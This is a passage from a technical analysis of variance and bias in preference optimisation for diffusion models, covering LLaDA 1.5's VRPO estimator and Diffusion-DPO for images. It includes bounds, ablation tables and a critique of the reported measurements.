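Only the second term changes, by a factor of 2. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) covers a related method for single answers rated good or bad. The paper bounds the variance with the square of a sum of two square roots, which keeps the cross term, and uses the mean squared length of the gradient instead of a uniform limit like C.

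The bound as Zhu and colleagues state it turns out to be true all the same, but it needs another proof. The variance of any random vector is half the mean squared distance between two independent draws of it. Call the weights in two such draws w₁ and w₂, with w₂ the smaller, and let d be the distance between the two score gradients. The two steps then differ by at most

w₂ · d + (w₁ − w₂) · C,

and by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality the square of this is at most

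d² + (w₁ − w₂)² · C² / (1 − w₂²).

If w₂ is at most 0.7, the denominator is above one half. The weights differ by at most a quarter of the difference between the two scores, so the fraction is at most C²/8 times the squared difference of the scores. If w₂ is above 0.7, the denominator can be small, but the weight curve is also flatter there, and the same bound holds. Averaging over both draws and halving gives (C²/8)V + W, so the result holds despite the gap in the published argument.

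### The bias needs only one of the two terms

In the 2025 version, Zhu and colleagues put the length of the bias itself on the left side of their first bound, not the mean error. The right side was the same, including √W. That term is unnecessary for the bias. Averaging the split of û − u removes its second part, because ∇ŝ is right on average and σ(−s) is a fixed number. (The bounded-gradient assumption is what allows the averaging and the differentiation to change places here.) What remains is

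‖ E û − u ‖ ≤ (C/4) · √V.

Noise in the score's gradient can bias the step only if the weight is noisy too. If the weight were exact, the noisy steps would average to the correct one over enough pairs and batches.

Splitting the bias once more shows what it consists of:

E û − u = { E σ(−ŝ) − σ(−s) } · ∇s + Cov( σ(−ŝ), ∇ŝ ).

The first part of the error is a wrong average weight, which makes the step too long or too short but does not change its direction. In the example, this part accounts for 0.12 of the error of 0.33, and the covariance accounts for the other 0.22. With many parameters, the covariance can change the step's direction.

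For small V, the covariance is close to −½ · σ(s) · σ(−s) · ∇V, so it moves the parameters towards lower score variance. The biased loss creates the same unwanted incentive. The length of the covariance is at most ¼ · √(V · W), because the standard deviation of the weight is at most √V/4.

Because of the curvature of the weight, the first part is at most V/20 times the length of ∇s. If V and W are proportional to 1/n, both limits are too, so the bias should fall as 1/n when the sampling budget grows. The limit (C/4)√V falls only as 1/√n, so it understates the benefit of extra samples.

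### Why shared sampling changes only the weight

The reference model is frozen. Its two ELBO estimates enter the score, but they contain no trainable parameters, so they vanish from the gradient:

∇ŝ = β · { ∇B̂_θ(y_w) − ∇B̂_θ(y_l) }.

Shared sampling uses the same noise levels and masks for the policy and the reference model, so their errors largely cancel in ŝ. The reference model is fixed and contributes nothing to ∇ŝ, so no such cancellation occurs there. The distribution of ∇ŝ, and so W, is the same whether or not the two models share masks. Shared sampling can therefore improve the gradient only through the weight on ∇ŝ.

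Zhu and colleagues come close to this point. When they turn to the variance of the score's gradient, they claim a reduction only for the larger budget and its allocation across noise levels, and leave shared sampling out. They don't say what follows from the omission. Since the weight lies between 0 and 1, no step can be longer than the score gradient it multiplies, and

Var û ≤ E‖ ∇ŝ ‖² = ‖ ∇s ‖² + W.

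The right side does not depend on the reference model, so the variance of the gradient stays below this bound however noisy its estimates make the score. The loss has no such bound, because it grows almost linearly as the score becomes more negative.

The measured variances fit this well. Zhu and colleagues repeated the calculation eight times for each of 128 preference pairs, with LLaDA as the reference and a checkpoint from the training run as the policy. Storing full gradients of the 8-billion-parameter model would have taken too much memory, so they recorded the gradient of one layer as a proxy, the up-projection in the feed-forward part of the first transformer block. The model's dimensions imply that this layer has about 50 million parameters, or 0.6% of the total. With four noised copies per answer, switching off shared sampling raised the score variance nearly a thousandfold, from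 2.2 to 2,183.7, and the gradient variance about fourfold, from 2.5 to 10.6.

The paper's bound is too loose to predict so small an increase. Even with C at its lowest possible value of about 4, the term (C²/8)V alone is more than 4,000 at the higher score variance, about 400 times the measured figure.

A third configuration used shared sampling but only one noised copy per answer. Its score variance was 44, a fiftieth of the value for four copies with separate sampling, but its gradient variance was higher, at 13.0 against 10.6. Ranking these two configurations by V would therefore put them in the wrong order for gradient variance. Using fewer copies makes ∇ŝ itself noisier, and sharing masks with the reference can't reduce that noise.

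An idealised case shows where a factor of four could come from. A score variance of 2,184 means a typical error of 47, so the weight is nearly always close to 0 or 1. If it is 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of ∇ŝ, and the correct weight is one half, then the variance of the step is ¼‖∇s‖² + ½W, compared with ¼W for the correct weight. The ratio is 2 + ‖∇s‖²/W, which equals the measured 4.2 if the squared length of the true score gradient is about 2.2 times W. In practice the weight and ∇ŝ are not independent, because the policy's own noise enters both, but one would expect a moderate increase.

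The ceiling applies to every layer, not only the proxy layer, because the same weight multiplies every layer's gradient. But the factor of four depends on the ratio of ‖∇s‖² to W, which may well differ between the first block and the last.

Gradient variance also understates the effect of separate sampling on training, because it leaves out bias. For a pair with s = 3, the correct weight is 0.05. If the noise is normally distributed, the average weight is 0.10 at a score variance of 2.2 and 0.47 at 2,184. A pair with s = 0 has an average weight of 0.50 at either level. Without shared sampling, training therefore gives about as much weight to pairs that the model already ranks with confidence as to pairs where it is undecided. The direction ∇s is still sensible for each pair, which may be why such a run doesn't collapse, but the weighting that distinguishes the DPO loss from a linear loss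 has almost disappeared. Zhu and colleagues did not measure the bias of the gradient, so these averages are calculated from the score variance, not observed.

### Measurements at fixed noise levels

Zhu and colleagues repeated the variance measurements on 128 pairs, using the same noise level t for both answers in each pair.

| Noise level t | Score variance V | Loss variance | Gradient variance |
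|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.0015 | 16.43 |
| 0.4 | 0.62 | 0.0020 | 10.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.0019 | 8.00 |
| 0.8 | 1.26 | 0.0037 | 7.84 |

Between t = 0.2 and t = 0.8 the score variance roughly doubles, and the loss variance broadly follows it, as the bounds for the loss suggest. The gradient variance halves over the same range, so W must be driving it here.

The factor L/l partly explains this. At t = 0.2, a fifth of the tokens are masked and each is weighted by 5, so the gradient depends heavily on which tokens are selected. At t = 0.8, most tokens are masked in every draw and each is weighted by 1.25. If each token's own gradient were the same in every draw, the variance would be proportional to (1 − t)/t and would fall by a factor of 16 from t = 0.2 to t = 0.8. The measured fall is much smaller, presumably because a token's gradient also depends on which other tokens are visible,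 and few are visible at high noise levels. Most of this effect is absent from the score because the reference model is evaluated with the same masks. A draw that selects hard tokens lowers both likelihood estimates, so their difference changes little.

Zhu and colleagues instead conclude that the choice of noise level is secondary, because the spread across noise levels is small beside the reduction "by orders of magnitude" that VRPO achieves. This is right for the score and the loss, but for the gradient the spread is a factor of 2.1. That is not negligible beside the factor of 4.2 gained from shared sampling or the factor of 8 gained by going from one noised copy to eight (from 13.0 to 1.6). Sampling low noise levels less often, with weights that keep the estimate unbiased, or drawing more maskings at those levels might reduce the gradient variance further. Zhu and colleagues leave such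 adaptive schedules to future work.

The absolute values need some caution. All four gradient variances are well above the 2.5 measured with random noise levels, although Zhu and colleagues state that they used the same estimator settings. Fixing the noise level removes one source of randomness, so with an equal budget the average over levels should be below 2.5, but it is 10.6. A budget of one copy would explain the gradient variances, since one copy at random levels gives 13.0. A different checkpoint might also explain them. The paper doesn't address the discrepancy, which affects comparisons with the other measurements more than the trend within the table, because the same procedure produced all four rows.

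## LLaDA 1.5: choosing a lower-variance estimator, and what it achieved

The bounds shrink when the estimated score varies less, and the gradient bounds also shrink when the score's gradient varies less. Zhu and colleagues reduce these variances by drawing more noised copies of each answer, giving every copy its own noise level, and evaluating the policy and the reference model on the same copies. None of these changes affects the average of ŝ, so the score estimate stays unbiased.

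### More copies, each at its own noise level

An ELBO estimate varies because training draws noise levels at random and then draws random maskings at each level. The law of total variance separates the two effects. Let A be the variance, from one noise level to another, of the average estimate at that level. Let B be the variance between maskings at the same level, averaged over all levels. With n_t levels and n_y maskings at each,

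variance of the ELBO estimate = A / n_t + B / (n_t · n_y).

Only drawing another noise level helps average out A, so A is divided by n_t. Each copy is masked with a new random draw, so B is divided by the total number of copies.

Suppose the estimates for an answer average −60 at half of the noise levels and −140 at the other half, and estimates from different maskings at any one level have a standard deviation of 20. Then the variance between levels, A, is 1,600, and the variance within a level, B, is 400. Four maskings at a single level give a variance of 1,600 + 100 = 1,700. One masking at each of four levels gives 400 + 100 = 500, with the same number of network passes.

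For a fixed budget n, the second term, B/n, does not depend on how the copies are split, and the first, A/n_t, is smallest when n_t = n. One masking per noise level is therefore the best split, unless A is zero, in which case all splits give the same variance. Adding maskings at the same noise levels cannot reduce the variance below A/n_t. In the 2025 version, Zhu and colleagues stated that the variance falls as 1/n, which holds only while the ratio n_t/n stays fixed. In 2026 they added that ratio to the formula.

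The proof covers a single ELBO, but the bounds depend on the variance of the score. The proof extends easily to the score when the policy and the reference share the same copies. The score is then the average over copies of the policy's value minus the reference's value, so the same formula holds with A and B computed from these differences. The formula also holds for the gradient of the score, with different values of A and B.

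Zhu and colleagues add that the data and the noising process determine A and B, which "cannot be reduced". This is true only for independent draws of the kind they use. Evenly spaced noise levels, which some policy-gradient methods use, would shrink the first term faster than 1/n_t, and a different masking rule can shrink B.

### The same copies for policy and reference

The score contains the policy's estimate minus the reference's estimate for each answer. If both estimates have variance v and their correlation is ρ, then

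variance of the difference = v + v − 2ρv = 2v(1 − ρ).

If the two estimates use separate masked copies, their correlation ρ is zero, so the variance of their difference, 2v(1 − ρ), is 2v. Sharing the copies makes ρ positive, because a masking that hides hard tokens lowers both estimates. At ρ = 0.99, the variance of the difference is a hundredth of its value with separate copies. Summing over both answers gives V = 4β²v(1 − ρ), if v and ρ are the same for each answer.

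At the first training step, the policy and the reference are the same network, so the true score is 0. Their estimates cancel exactly when computed on shared copies, so ŝ is also 0, but with separate copies ŝ contains the noise of all four estimates.

Simulation textbooks call this method common random numbers. Someone comparing two checkout layouts for a shop would simulate both with the same stream of customers, so that a lucky stream can't favour one layout. Zhu and colleagues call it antithetic sampling, a term that usually refers to pairing each random draw with a mirrored one, such as u with 1 − u, to make two estimates negatively correlated before averaging them. The average of two estimates with variance v and correlation ρ has variance v(1 + ρ)/2, so negative correlation reduces it, whereas positive correlation reduces the variance of a difference. The name can be defended by treating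 the reference's estimate with its minus sign as the second quantity.

### Masking an exact number of tokens

The basic form of the ELBO masks each token independently with probability t, so the number of masks varies by chance, and the factor 1/t doesn't correct for that. If an answer has 100 tokens and the network gives every masked token a log-probability of −0.5, the correct value is −50. At t = 0.2 the expected number of masks is 20, but a draw with 26 gives −65 and a draw with 14 gives −35. The standard deviation of the estimate is 10. Masking exactly 20 tokens and multiplying their summed log-probability by 100/20 gives −50 every time.

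The two forms have the same average over noise levels. In the basic form, averaging over t gives maskings of l tokens a total weight of 1/l. The exact form gives them the same weight, because it chooses l with probability 1/L and multiplies by L/l.

In theory, the exact form has a much larger advantage than Zhu and colleagues claim. Following the original LLaDA paper, they say only that it typically has lower variance. In the example, the variance at level t is 25(1 − t)/t, which grows so fast near t = 0 that its average over all levels is infinite. The average is also infinite for any network that is less than certain about its last few masked tokens. This causes little trouble in practice, because the average grows slowly as the lowest level drawn approaches 0. If training never draws a level below 0.001, the average is about 148. Shared sampling removes part of this noise from the score,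 because both models receive the same number of masks, but it doesn't remove any from the score's gradient.

### The training run

Zhu and colleagues started with LLaDA 8B Instruct, which had been pretrained on 2.3 trillion tokens and fine-tuned on 4.5 million prompt-answer pairs. They trained it for one pass over 350,000 preference pairs with β = 0.2 and n = 8, using eight noise levels with one masking each. For stability, they added an ordinary supervised loss with a weight of 0.05. The run took about 405 hours of H100 GPU time, roughly eight times what one masked copy per answer would need but less than 0.5% of the compute used for pretraining. They had no hardware to spare for a hyperparameter search.

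The pairs came from an internal collection, about 35% creative writing, 14% mathematics and 5% code. Zhu and colleagues used reward models to select good examples and replaced some of the preferred answers with outputs from stronger language models. Some of the improvement over the starting model may therefore come from imitating the stronger models rather than from reducing the estimator's variance.

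The batch size was 64. If that means 64 pairs, one pass over the data would take about 5,470 steps, but the published loss curves end at step 500. Zhu and colleagues pack several short examples into each sequence of 4,096 tokens, so a batch may instead be 64 sequences with about 11 pairs in each. Otherwise, the curves cover only about the first tenth of the run.

### The ablation

Zhu and colleagues trained the model with several sampling schemes to separate the effects of the three choices. In the table, "4×1" means four noise levels with one masking each. "Sep." means separate sampling for the policy and the reference, and the other trained models use shared sampling. They call the 1×1 sep. run naive DPO, and the 8×1 run is LLaDA 1.5.

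| | Start | 1×1 sep. | 4×1 sep. | 1×1 | 1×4 | 2×2 | 4×1 | 8×1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score variance V | – | – | 2,183.7 | 44.0 | 7.3 | 4.7 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Loss variance | – | – | 62.0 | 0.087 | 0.032 | 0.0073 | 0.0031 | 0.0026 |
| Gradient variance | – | – | 10.6 | 13.0 | 4.7 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| GSM8K | 78.6 | 80.7 | 82.0 | 80.1 | 81.4 | 82.3 | 82.8 | 83.3 |
| Math | 42.2 | 41.6 | 42.4 | 41.7 | 41.9 | 42.4 | 42.3 | 42.6 |
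| GPQA | 33.3 | 34.3 | 35.9 | 34.3 | 34.9 | 36.4 | 36.4 | 36.9 |
| HumanEval | 49.4 | 48.2 | 47.0 | 50.6 | 48.2 | 48.8 | 51.2 | 52.4 |
| MBPP | 41.0 | 41.4 | 41.2 | 40.6 | 40.8 | 41.0 | 42.8 | 42.8 |
| IFEval | 62.2 | 62.0 | 65.8 | 63.9 | 64.8 | 66.2 | 66.1 | 66.2 |
| Arena-Hard | 10.0 | 11.9 | 15.6 | 13.5 | 13.8 | 13.4 | 13.9 | 14.3 |
| AlignBench | 5.4 | 5.8 | 5.9 | 5.6 | 5.8 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
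| MTBench | 7.2 | 7.1 | 7.2 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.2 | 7.4 | 7.3 |
| Mean of the first seven tests | 45.2 | 45.7 | 47.1 | 46.4 | 46.5 | 47.2 | 47.9 | 48.4 |

GSM8K and Math test mathematics, GPQA tests graduate-level science, HumanEval and MBPP test programming, and IFEval tests how well a model follows precise instructions. A GPT-4 model judges the answers on Arena-Hard, AlignBench and MTBench. The last row, added here, is a plain average. It leaves out AlignBench and MTBench because their scores only go up to 10.

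LLaDA 1.5 beats its starting model on all nine tests, while naive DPO improves five scores and worsens four. LLaDA 1.5 scores 2.6 points higher than naive DPO on average, but a better estimator would gain less than that without extra computation, since LLaDA 1.5 also used eight times as many copies.

Four runs with one masking per level allow a cleaner comparison. Going from one copy to four raised the average by 1.4 points with separate sampling and by 1.5 with shared sampling. Sharing raised it by 0.7 points with one copy and by 0.8 with four. Extra copies helped about twice as much as sharing, even though sharing cut the score variance about a thousandfold at four copies. Gradient variance is a better guide to these gains, since sharing cut it by a factor of 4.2 at four copies and going from one shared copy to four cut it by 5.2. This fits the earlier result that sharing improves only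 the weight on each step.

Among the five shared runs, the average rises every time the score variance falls. The separate run does not follow this pattern. Its score variance is 50 times that of the shared run with one copy, yet it does better on all nine tests except HumanEval.

### Does the variance follow the formula?

The formula for A and B is an identity for independent draws, so the measurements ought to obey it. Two of the shared runs are enough to solve for the constants. The 4×1 run gives (A + B)/4 = 2.2 and the 1×4 run gives A + B/4 = 7.3, so A is 6.8 and B is 2. Most of the variance of a single copy then comes from its noise level, which is why the allocation matters so much for the score. The same calculation for the gradient gives about 2.9 and 7.1, so there the maskings matter more. (For the gradient the formula is only approximate, because the weight on each step varies too.)

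| Scheme | V, predicted | V, reported | Gradient variance, predicted | Gradient variance, reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 | 3.9 | 4.7 | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| 8×1 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 1×1 | 8.8 | 44.0 | 10.0 | 13.0 |

Five of these predictions are within about 30% of the reported values. The sixth, the score variance for one copy, is too low by a factor of five. No other values of A and B can fix this, because drawing four maskings at a level instead of one divides the variance by at most four. The variance of 7.3 reported for 1×4 therefore implies at most 29.2 for 1×1, well below the reported 44.0. Zhu and colleagues cite the fall from 44.0 to 1.0 as confirmation of their result on the sampling budget, but the variance fell by a factor of 44 with only eight times as many copies, which contradicts the 1/n law.

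A likely explanation is that the measurements used different checkpoints. Zhu and colleagues describe the policy as "a model checkpoint" from training but don't say whether all six columns used the same one. If each column used a checkpoint from its own run, the one-copy policy may have moved further from the reference. That would increase the variance of the difference between the two models but hardly affect the score's gradient, which doesn't involve the reference. The one-copy figures match this pattern, with a normal gradient variance and an inflated score variance. The discrepancy could also be due to chance, since each figure rests on 128 pairs with eight repetitions, and a few long answers with extreme estimates could dominate the average.

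The reported loss variances may be for averages over batches of 16 pairs rather than for single pairs. Zhu and colleagues processed the pairs in batches of that size but don't say which losses they recorded. With separate sampling, the reported loss variance is 62.0 and V is 2,183.7. If the noise is symmetric and much larger than the score, the variance of one pair's loss should be at least about V/4, or 546. For the average loss of a batch, normally distributed noise would give a variance of about 47, much nearer to 62.0. If they did record batch averages, the other loss variances would also need multiplying by 16 before being compared with the theorem's bound, which applies to a single pair. The loss variance of LLaDA 1.5 would then be 0.04, still far below the bound.

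### How strongly the two models' estimates agree

Shared sampling lowers variance only if the policy's and the reference model's estimates for the same answer are positively correlated. To check this during training, Zhu and colleagues took 128 examples, used the same masks for both models, and computed the correlation between the two sets of ELBO estimates. It was 0.999985 at step 20, 0.999848 at step 100 and 0.999152 for the finished model.

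These are correlations across different examples, but the formula uses the correlation over repeated maskings of one fixed answer. Both models give a long answer a much lower log-likelihood than a short one, and this alone produces a high correlation. If the variance between answers were 99 times the sampling variance, the correlation across examples would be 0.99 even with independent maskings.

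The ablation offers more direct evidence. If the variances are equal, the ratio of V under shared sampling to V under separate sampling equals 1 − ρ. The measured ratio is 2.2/2,183.7, or about 0.001, so ρ is about 0.999, provided both measurements used similar checkpoints. The same figures give v ≈ 13,600 for an estimate from four copies. A single ELBO estimate therefore has a standard deviation of about 117, which is very large compared with a typical preference score of a few units or less.

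The gap between the reported correlations and 1 grew tenfold between steps 20 and 100, and then more than fivefold by the end of training. Shared sampling therefore works best at the start and becomes less effective as the policy moves away from the reference. A fivefold difference between checkpoints would also be enough to explain the odd figure of 44.

### What the loss curves show

Zhu and colleagues plot the training loss on an axis from 0.4 to 1.0 for the runs with shared sampling and from 10 to 70 for the two runs with separate sampling. Yet at the first step, every pair has a true loss of log 2, or about 0.69, regardless of the sampling scheme.

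Almost all of the difference is bias. Normally distributed noise with a variance of 2,184 around a score of 0 gives an average loss of 18.6. One copy has four times the variance, which gives about 37. Both values are on the scale of the plot, and the true loss is less than a twentieth of either. Smoothing the curves, as Zhu and colleagues do, does not remove this bias.

LLaDA 1.5 also reports that the loss falls faster and ends lower with variance reduction, which it describes as consistent with better optimisation. The smoother curves do reflect lower variance, but the lower loss is weaker evidence of better optimisation because each curve includes the bias of its own estimator. Two equally good models would show different losses if one run used a noisier score. A fair comparison would evaluate all the finished models with the same large number of shared copies.

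The loss curves give another reason to doubt that a variance of 44 is typical of the one-copy run. With normally distributed noise of that variance, the average loss would be about 2.7 for pairs with a score of 0 and 1.5 for pairs with a score of 3, but the plot's loss axis ends at 1.0. Most pairs must therefore have had much less noise for most of training.

### More copies or more pairs?

In the ablation, every run presumably used the same pairs, so the runs with more copies also used more computation. Someone with a fixed amount of computation faces a different choice, because each extra copy leaves room for fewer pairs in a batch. Suppose the number of pairs m times the number of copies n must equal a constant K. Let D be the variance of the loss from pair to pair, and let P be the Monte Carlo variance of one pair's loss with a single copy. As long as the Monte Carlo variance falls as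 1/n, the 2025 decomposition gives

variance of the batch loss = (1/m) · (D + P/n) = (n · D + P) / K.

The Monte Carlo part, P/K, is the same for every n. The part from the choice of pairs grows with n, because the batch contains fewer of them. Judged by variance alone, the best choice is one copy each of as many pairs as possible. (Very noisy scores can be an exception. For pairs with clearly positive scores, the loss variance can fall faster than 1/n as the estimates move onto the flat part of the curve.)

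Bias changes the answer because extra copies reduce it but a larger batch doesn't. For example, suppose K = 512, D = 0.1 and the score variance with one copy is 1.6. If all scores are near zero, P is about 0.4 and the bias is about V/8.

| | 512 pairs, 1 copy | 64 pairs, 8 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the batch loss | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Bias | 0.20 | 0.025 |
| Root mean square error | 0.20 | 0.05 |

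Using eight copies makes the batch loss noisier but its total error about four times smaller. This advantage grows over a training run because random errors partly cancel from step to step, while the bias persists. The same reasoning applies to the gradient, except that bias there matters only to the extent that it changes the direction or relative size of the steps.

The other argument for extra copies is that preference pairs may be scarce. Zhu and colleagues had 350,000 filtered pairs and used each once. When no more good pairs are available, extra computation can only go into more copies or more passes over the data. Eight passes with one copy would take about as much computation as one pass with eight copies, but every update would keep the larger bias. They did not test this alternative or make any other comparison with m × n held constant, since their "fixed sampling budget" fixes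 only n.

### How firm are the gains?

Zhu and colleagues retrained LLaDA 1.5 with two more random seeds and reported the mean and standard deviation of the three runs' scores on six tests.

| | Start | Three runs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.6 | 82.9 ± 0.6 | 81.4 to 84.3 |
| Math | 42.2 | 43.0 ± 0.3 | 42.2 to 43.8 |
| GPQA | 33.3 | 35.7 ± 1.0 | 33.1 to 38.3 |
| HumanEval | 49.4 | 52.0 ± 0.7 | 50.3 to 53.7 |
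| MBPP | 41.0 | 42.3 ± 0.8 | 40.4 to 44.1 |
| IFEval | 62.2 | 65.1 ± 0.9 | 62.8 to 67.4 |

All six mean scores are higher than the starting model's. The interval clearly lies entirely above the starting model's score for only three of the six tasks, GSM8K, HumanEval and IFEval, although Zhu and colleagues write that it does for most. For Math, the lower end equals the starting model's score. They ran the other sampling schemes only once, so the ablation has no error bars. If those runs vary as much as these, differences of half a point between columns mean little, but the 3.2-point difference on GSM8K between one shared copy and eight is hard to attribute to chance.

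The gains also depend on how the model generates its answers. LLaDA can fill in an answer block by block, or fill in the whole answer and repeatedly re-mask the lowest-confidence tokens. LLaDA 1.5 scores 4.8 points higher than its predecessor on HumanEval and 4.5 higher on IFEval when generating block by block, but 2.4 and 2.1 points lower when re-masking across the whole answer. Zhu and colleagues report scores from the best method for each model and test, after tuning the answer and block lengths for both models.

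The effects were smaller when training used Math Step DPO 10K, a public set of about 10,000 mathematical preference pairs. The GSM8K score went from 78.6 to 77.1 with naive DPO and to 78.8 with VRPO. The Math score went from 42.2 to 42.1 with naive DPO and to 42.6 with VRPO. VRPO seems to have prevented a drop on GSM8K, but its gains of 0.2 and 0.4 points are about the size of the variation between seeds. Zhu and colleagues describe this as the same trend as in their main experiment, although naive DPO had raised GSM8K by 2.1 points there.

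In the 2025 version, Zhu and colleagues included four tests of general knowledge and reasoning that they later dropped. Three scores stayed the same or rose by at most half a point, while MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 37.0 to 35.7. They suspected an "alignment tax", a loss of basic ability that sometimes accompanies preference training.

The Arena-Hard result fits the theory least well. The run with separate sampling had by far the highest score variance measured, yet it achieved the best Arena-Hard score in the ablation, 15.6. The same scheme with shared sampling scored 13.9, and LLaDA 1.5 scored 14.3. On their project page, Zhu and colleagues state that allocation and shared sampling improve results "without any additional cost". With four copies, shared sampling improved results on six of nine tests, tied on one, and did worse on two, slightly on Math and more on Arena-Hard.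 The Arena-Hard gap could be chance, since the repeated runs left out the tests that rely on a judge model.

Zhu and colleagues respond that variance reduction improves optimisation, while benchmark scores also depend on generalisation. They suggest that separate sampling may expose the model to "a broader diversity of data patterns". This explanation is doubtful, because the policy receives the same number and kind of masked copies under both schemes. Separate sampling changes only the copies that the reference model receives, and the reference model affects the update only through the weight.

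The weights suggest another possible explanation. Separate sampling gives well-ranked pairs almost as much weight as undecided ones, so they keep influencing training. The policy may then move further towards the style of the preferred answers, which a judge model could reward even as HumanEval scores fall. A run with shared sampling and a constant weight of one half for every pair would test this. If it also scored well on Arena-Hard, the altered weighting would be the likely cause.

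## Diffusion-DPO for images: training on one noise sample per pair

LLaDA 1.5 averages eight noised copies of each answer before it applies the log-sigmoid. For image diffusion models, whose exact likelihood also takes a lot of compute, a single copy had already become standard. *Diffusion Model Alignment Using Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), by Wallace, Dang and colleagues, adapted DPO to these models. The method, Diffusion-DPO, draws one noise level for each pair of images, but it trains on an upper bound on the intended loss.

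### From a whole denoising path to one step

An image diffusion model starts from pure noise and removes it in T steps, typically 100 to 1,000. Training mixes a finished image x_0 with Gaussian noise ε to get x_t = α_t x_0 + σ_t ε, where a higher t means more noise. The network learns to predict ε from x_t.

Many denoising paths can end in the same image, so its probability is again an average that nobody can compute in full. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a textbook, sets out the way round this. A path's probability is a product over its steps, and policy and reference start from the same pure noise. The log-ratio of the two models along a path is therefore a sum of T terms. For a pair of images, step t contributes

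Δ_t = log{ π_θ(x_{t−1}^w | x_t^w) / π_ref(x_{t−1}^w | x_t^w) } − log{ π_θ(x_{t−1}^l | x_t^l) / π_ref(x_{t−1}^l | x_t^l) },

with w for the preferred image and l for the rejected one. The average ought to run over the paths by which the policy itself could have produced each image. Sampling those is too costly, so Diffusion-DPO substitutes paths made by adding noise to the finished image, a step that *Linear-DPO* (2026) writes out. The score becomes

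s = β · E{ Σ_t Δ_t } = E{ βT · Δ_t },

where the second average also runs over a step t drawn uniformly from 1 to T. This is the ELBO-based score in another form, because the probability of the noising process cancels between policy and reference. The ELBO gap therefore affects Diffusion-DPO too.

Each denoising step is Gaussian, so its log-ratio reduces to a comparison of squared prediction errors:

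Δ_t = −λ_t · { D(x_t^w) − D(x_t^l) }, where D(x_t) = ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖² − ‖ε − ε_ref(x_t, t)‖².

The factor λ_t depends only on the noise schedule. The score is positive when the policy has improved on the reference more for the preferred image than for the rejected one.

With ℓ again for −log σ, the intended loss is ℓ(s), with the average inside the curve. *Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision* (2025) shows both this form and the next step, in which Jensen's inequality moves the average outside:

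ℓ(s) = ℓ( E{ βT · Δ_t } ) ≤ E{ ℓ( βT · Δ_t ) }.

The textbook moves the averages outside ℓ in two stages. Moving the average over paths outside still leaves T steps to evaluate on each path. Moving the average over steps outside as well leaves one step to evaluate, with its term multiplied by T. Training then draws one t, computes ŝ₁ = βT · Δ_t, and follows the gradient of ℓ(ŝ₁). This takes four network evaluations per pair, compared with 32 in LLaDA 1.5.

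### Shared noise, and the factors β and T

The log-ratio compares the policy and the reference on the same path, so both always receive the same noised image. Shared sampling is therefore built into Diffusion-DPO, while LLaDA 1.5 had to add it as a separate technique.

Both images in a pair also get the same t, but descriptions differ on whether they share ε. The textbook uses one ε for both "for variance reduction". *Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Lee, Li and colleagues, 2025) draws a separate ε for each image. Sharing ε lowers the variance only if D(x_t^w) and D(x_t^l) tend to rise and fall together, which is far less certain for two different images than for two similar models on one image. The choice also changes the objective, because the upper bound depends on the whole distribution of ŝ₁, not just its average.

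The factor T greatly increases the variance. If the T contributions were independent with variance v each, their sum would have variance Tv. One contribution multiplied by T has a variance of at least T²v, which is 1,000 times as large when T = 1,000.

Doubling β quadruples the score variance V if the models stay fixed, but training changes them. The score that fits a given preference is the same for any β, so with twice the β the policy needs only about half the change from the reference. For small changes, the mean and the scatter of D both shrink roughly in proportion, and the two effects on V cancel. A large β makes the score respond strongly to small updates, so the log-sigmoid flattens early and the policy stays close to the reference. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) observed this pattern in *SIPO*, with more conservative updates at larger β and degraded performance at smaller values.

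### Biased for one target, unbiased for another

*Diffusion-SDPO* (2025) calls the loss at a single random t an unbiased estimator, while Zhu and colleagues prove for LLaDA 1.5 that a noisy score makes the loss biased. Both claims are correct because they concern different targets. The one-sample loss is an unbiased estimate of the upper bound E ℓ(ŝ₁), which is its mean. As an estimate of ℓ(s), it is too high on average by E ℓ(ŝ₁) − ℓ(s), which is at most V/8.

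Suppose that βTλ_t is 5,000 and that D(x_t^l) − D(x_t^w) is 0.0006 or −0.0002 with equal probability. The score is then 3 or −1, with a mean of 1. The losses at these two scores are 0.049 and 1.313, so the upper bound is their average, 0.681. The intended loss, calculated from the mean score, is 0.313.

The one-sample loss is an unbiased estimate of the upper bound, and its gradient is an unbiased estimate of the bound's gradient, so the usual theory of stochastic gradient descent applies. A low upper bound also guarantees a low value of the intended loss, ℓ(s). But some models that minimise the intended loss don't minimise the upper bound. If three quarters of people prefer the first image, the expected loss for any single draw is lowest at a score of 1.10, so the upper bound is lowest when every noise level gives 1.10. Those scores also minimise the intended loss, but so does any other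 mixture of scores that averages 1.10.

Real networks can't make the score constant across noise samples. Suppose that everyone prefers the same image and that the scatter grows with the score, so that each one-sample score is either 3 times or −1 times the mean. The intended loss keeps falling as the mean score rises, but the one-sample loss is lowest at a mean score of 0.45 and increases beyond it. Training on one sample thus restrains the policy in a way that β does not account for, most strongly on pairs with noisy scores.

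Training on the upper bound also pushes the model to rank each pair correctly at every noise level, although people judged only finished images. *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (2025) interprets the bound this way, treating each level as having its own implicit reward, whose scale differs between levels. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026), which trains a reward model on noised images, assumes that comparisons become less certain as noise increases. This keeps very noisy images from contributing "uninformative, high-variance gradients".

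### Why more samples cannot raise the bias

If we average n independent one-sample scores to get ŝ_n and then apply the log-sigmoid, the expected loss never increases as n grows.

To see this, take n + 1 samples and leave out each in turn. This gives n + 1 means, m_1 to m_{n+1}, of n samples each. Every sample appears in n of them, so their average is the mean of all n + 1 samples. Since ℓ curves upwards,

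ℓ( ŝ_{n+1} ) = ℓ( (1/(n+1)) · Σ_i m_i ) ≤ (1/(n+1)) · Σ_i ℓ( m_i ).

Each m_i has the same distribution as ŝ_n, so taking expectations gives E ℓ(ŝ_{n+1}) ≤ E ℓ(ŝ_n). The intended loss ℓ(s) does not depend on n, so the bias can't rise as n grows, and it falls strictly unless the score has no noise.

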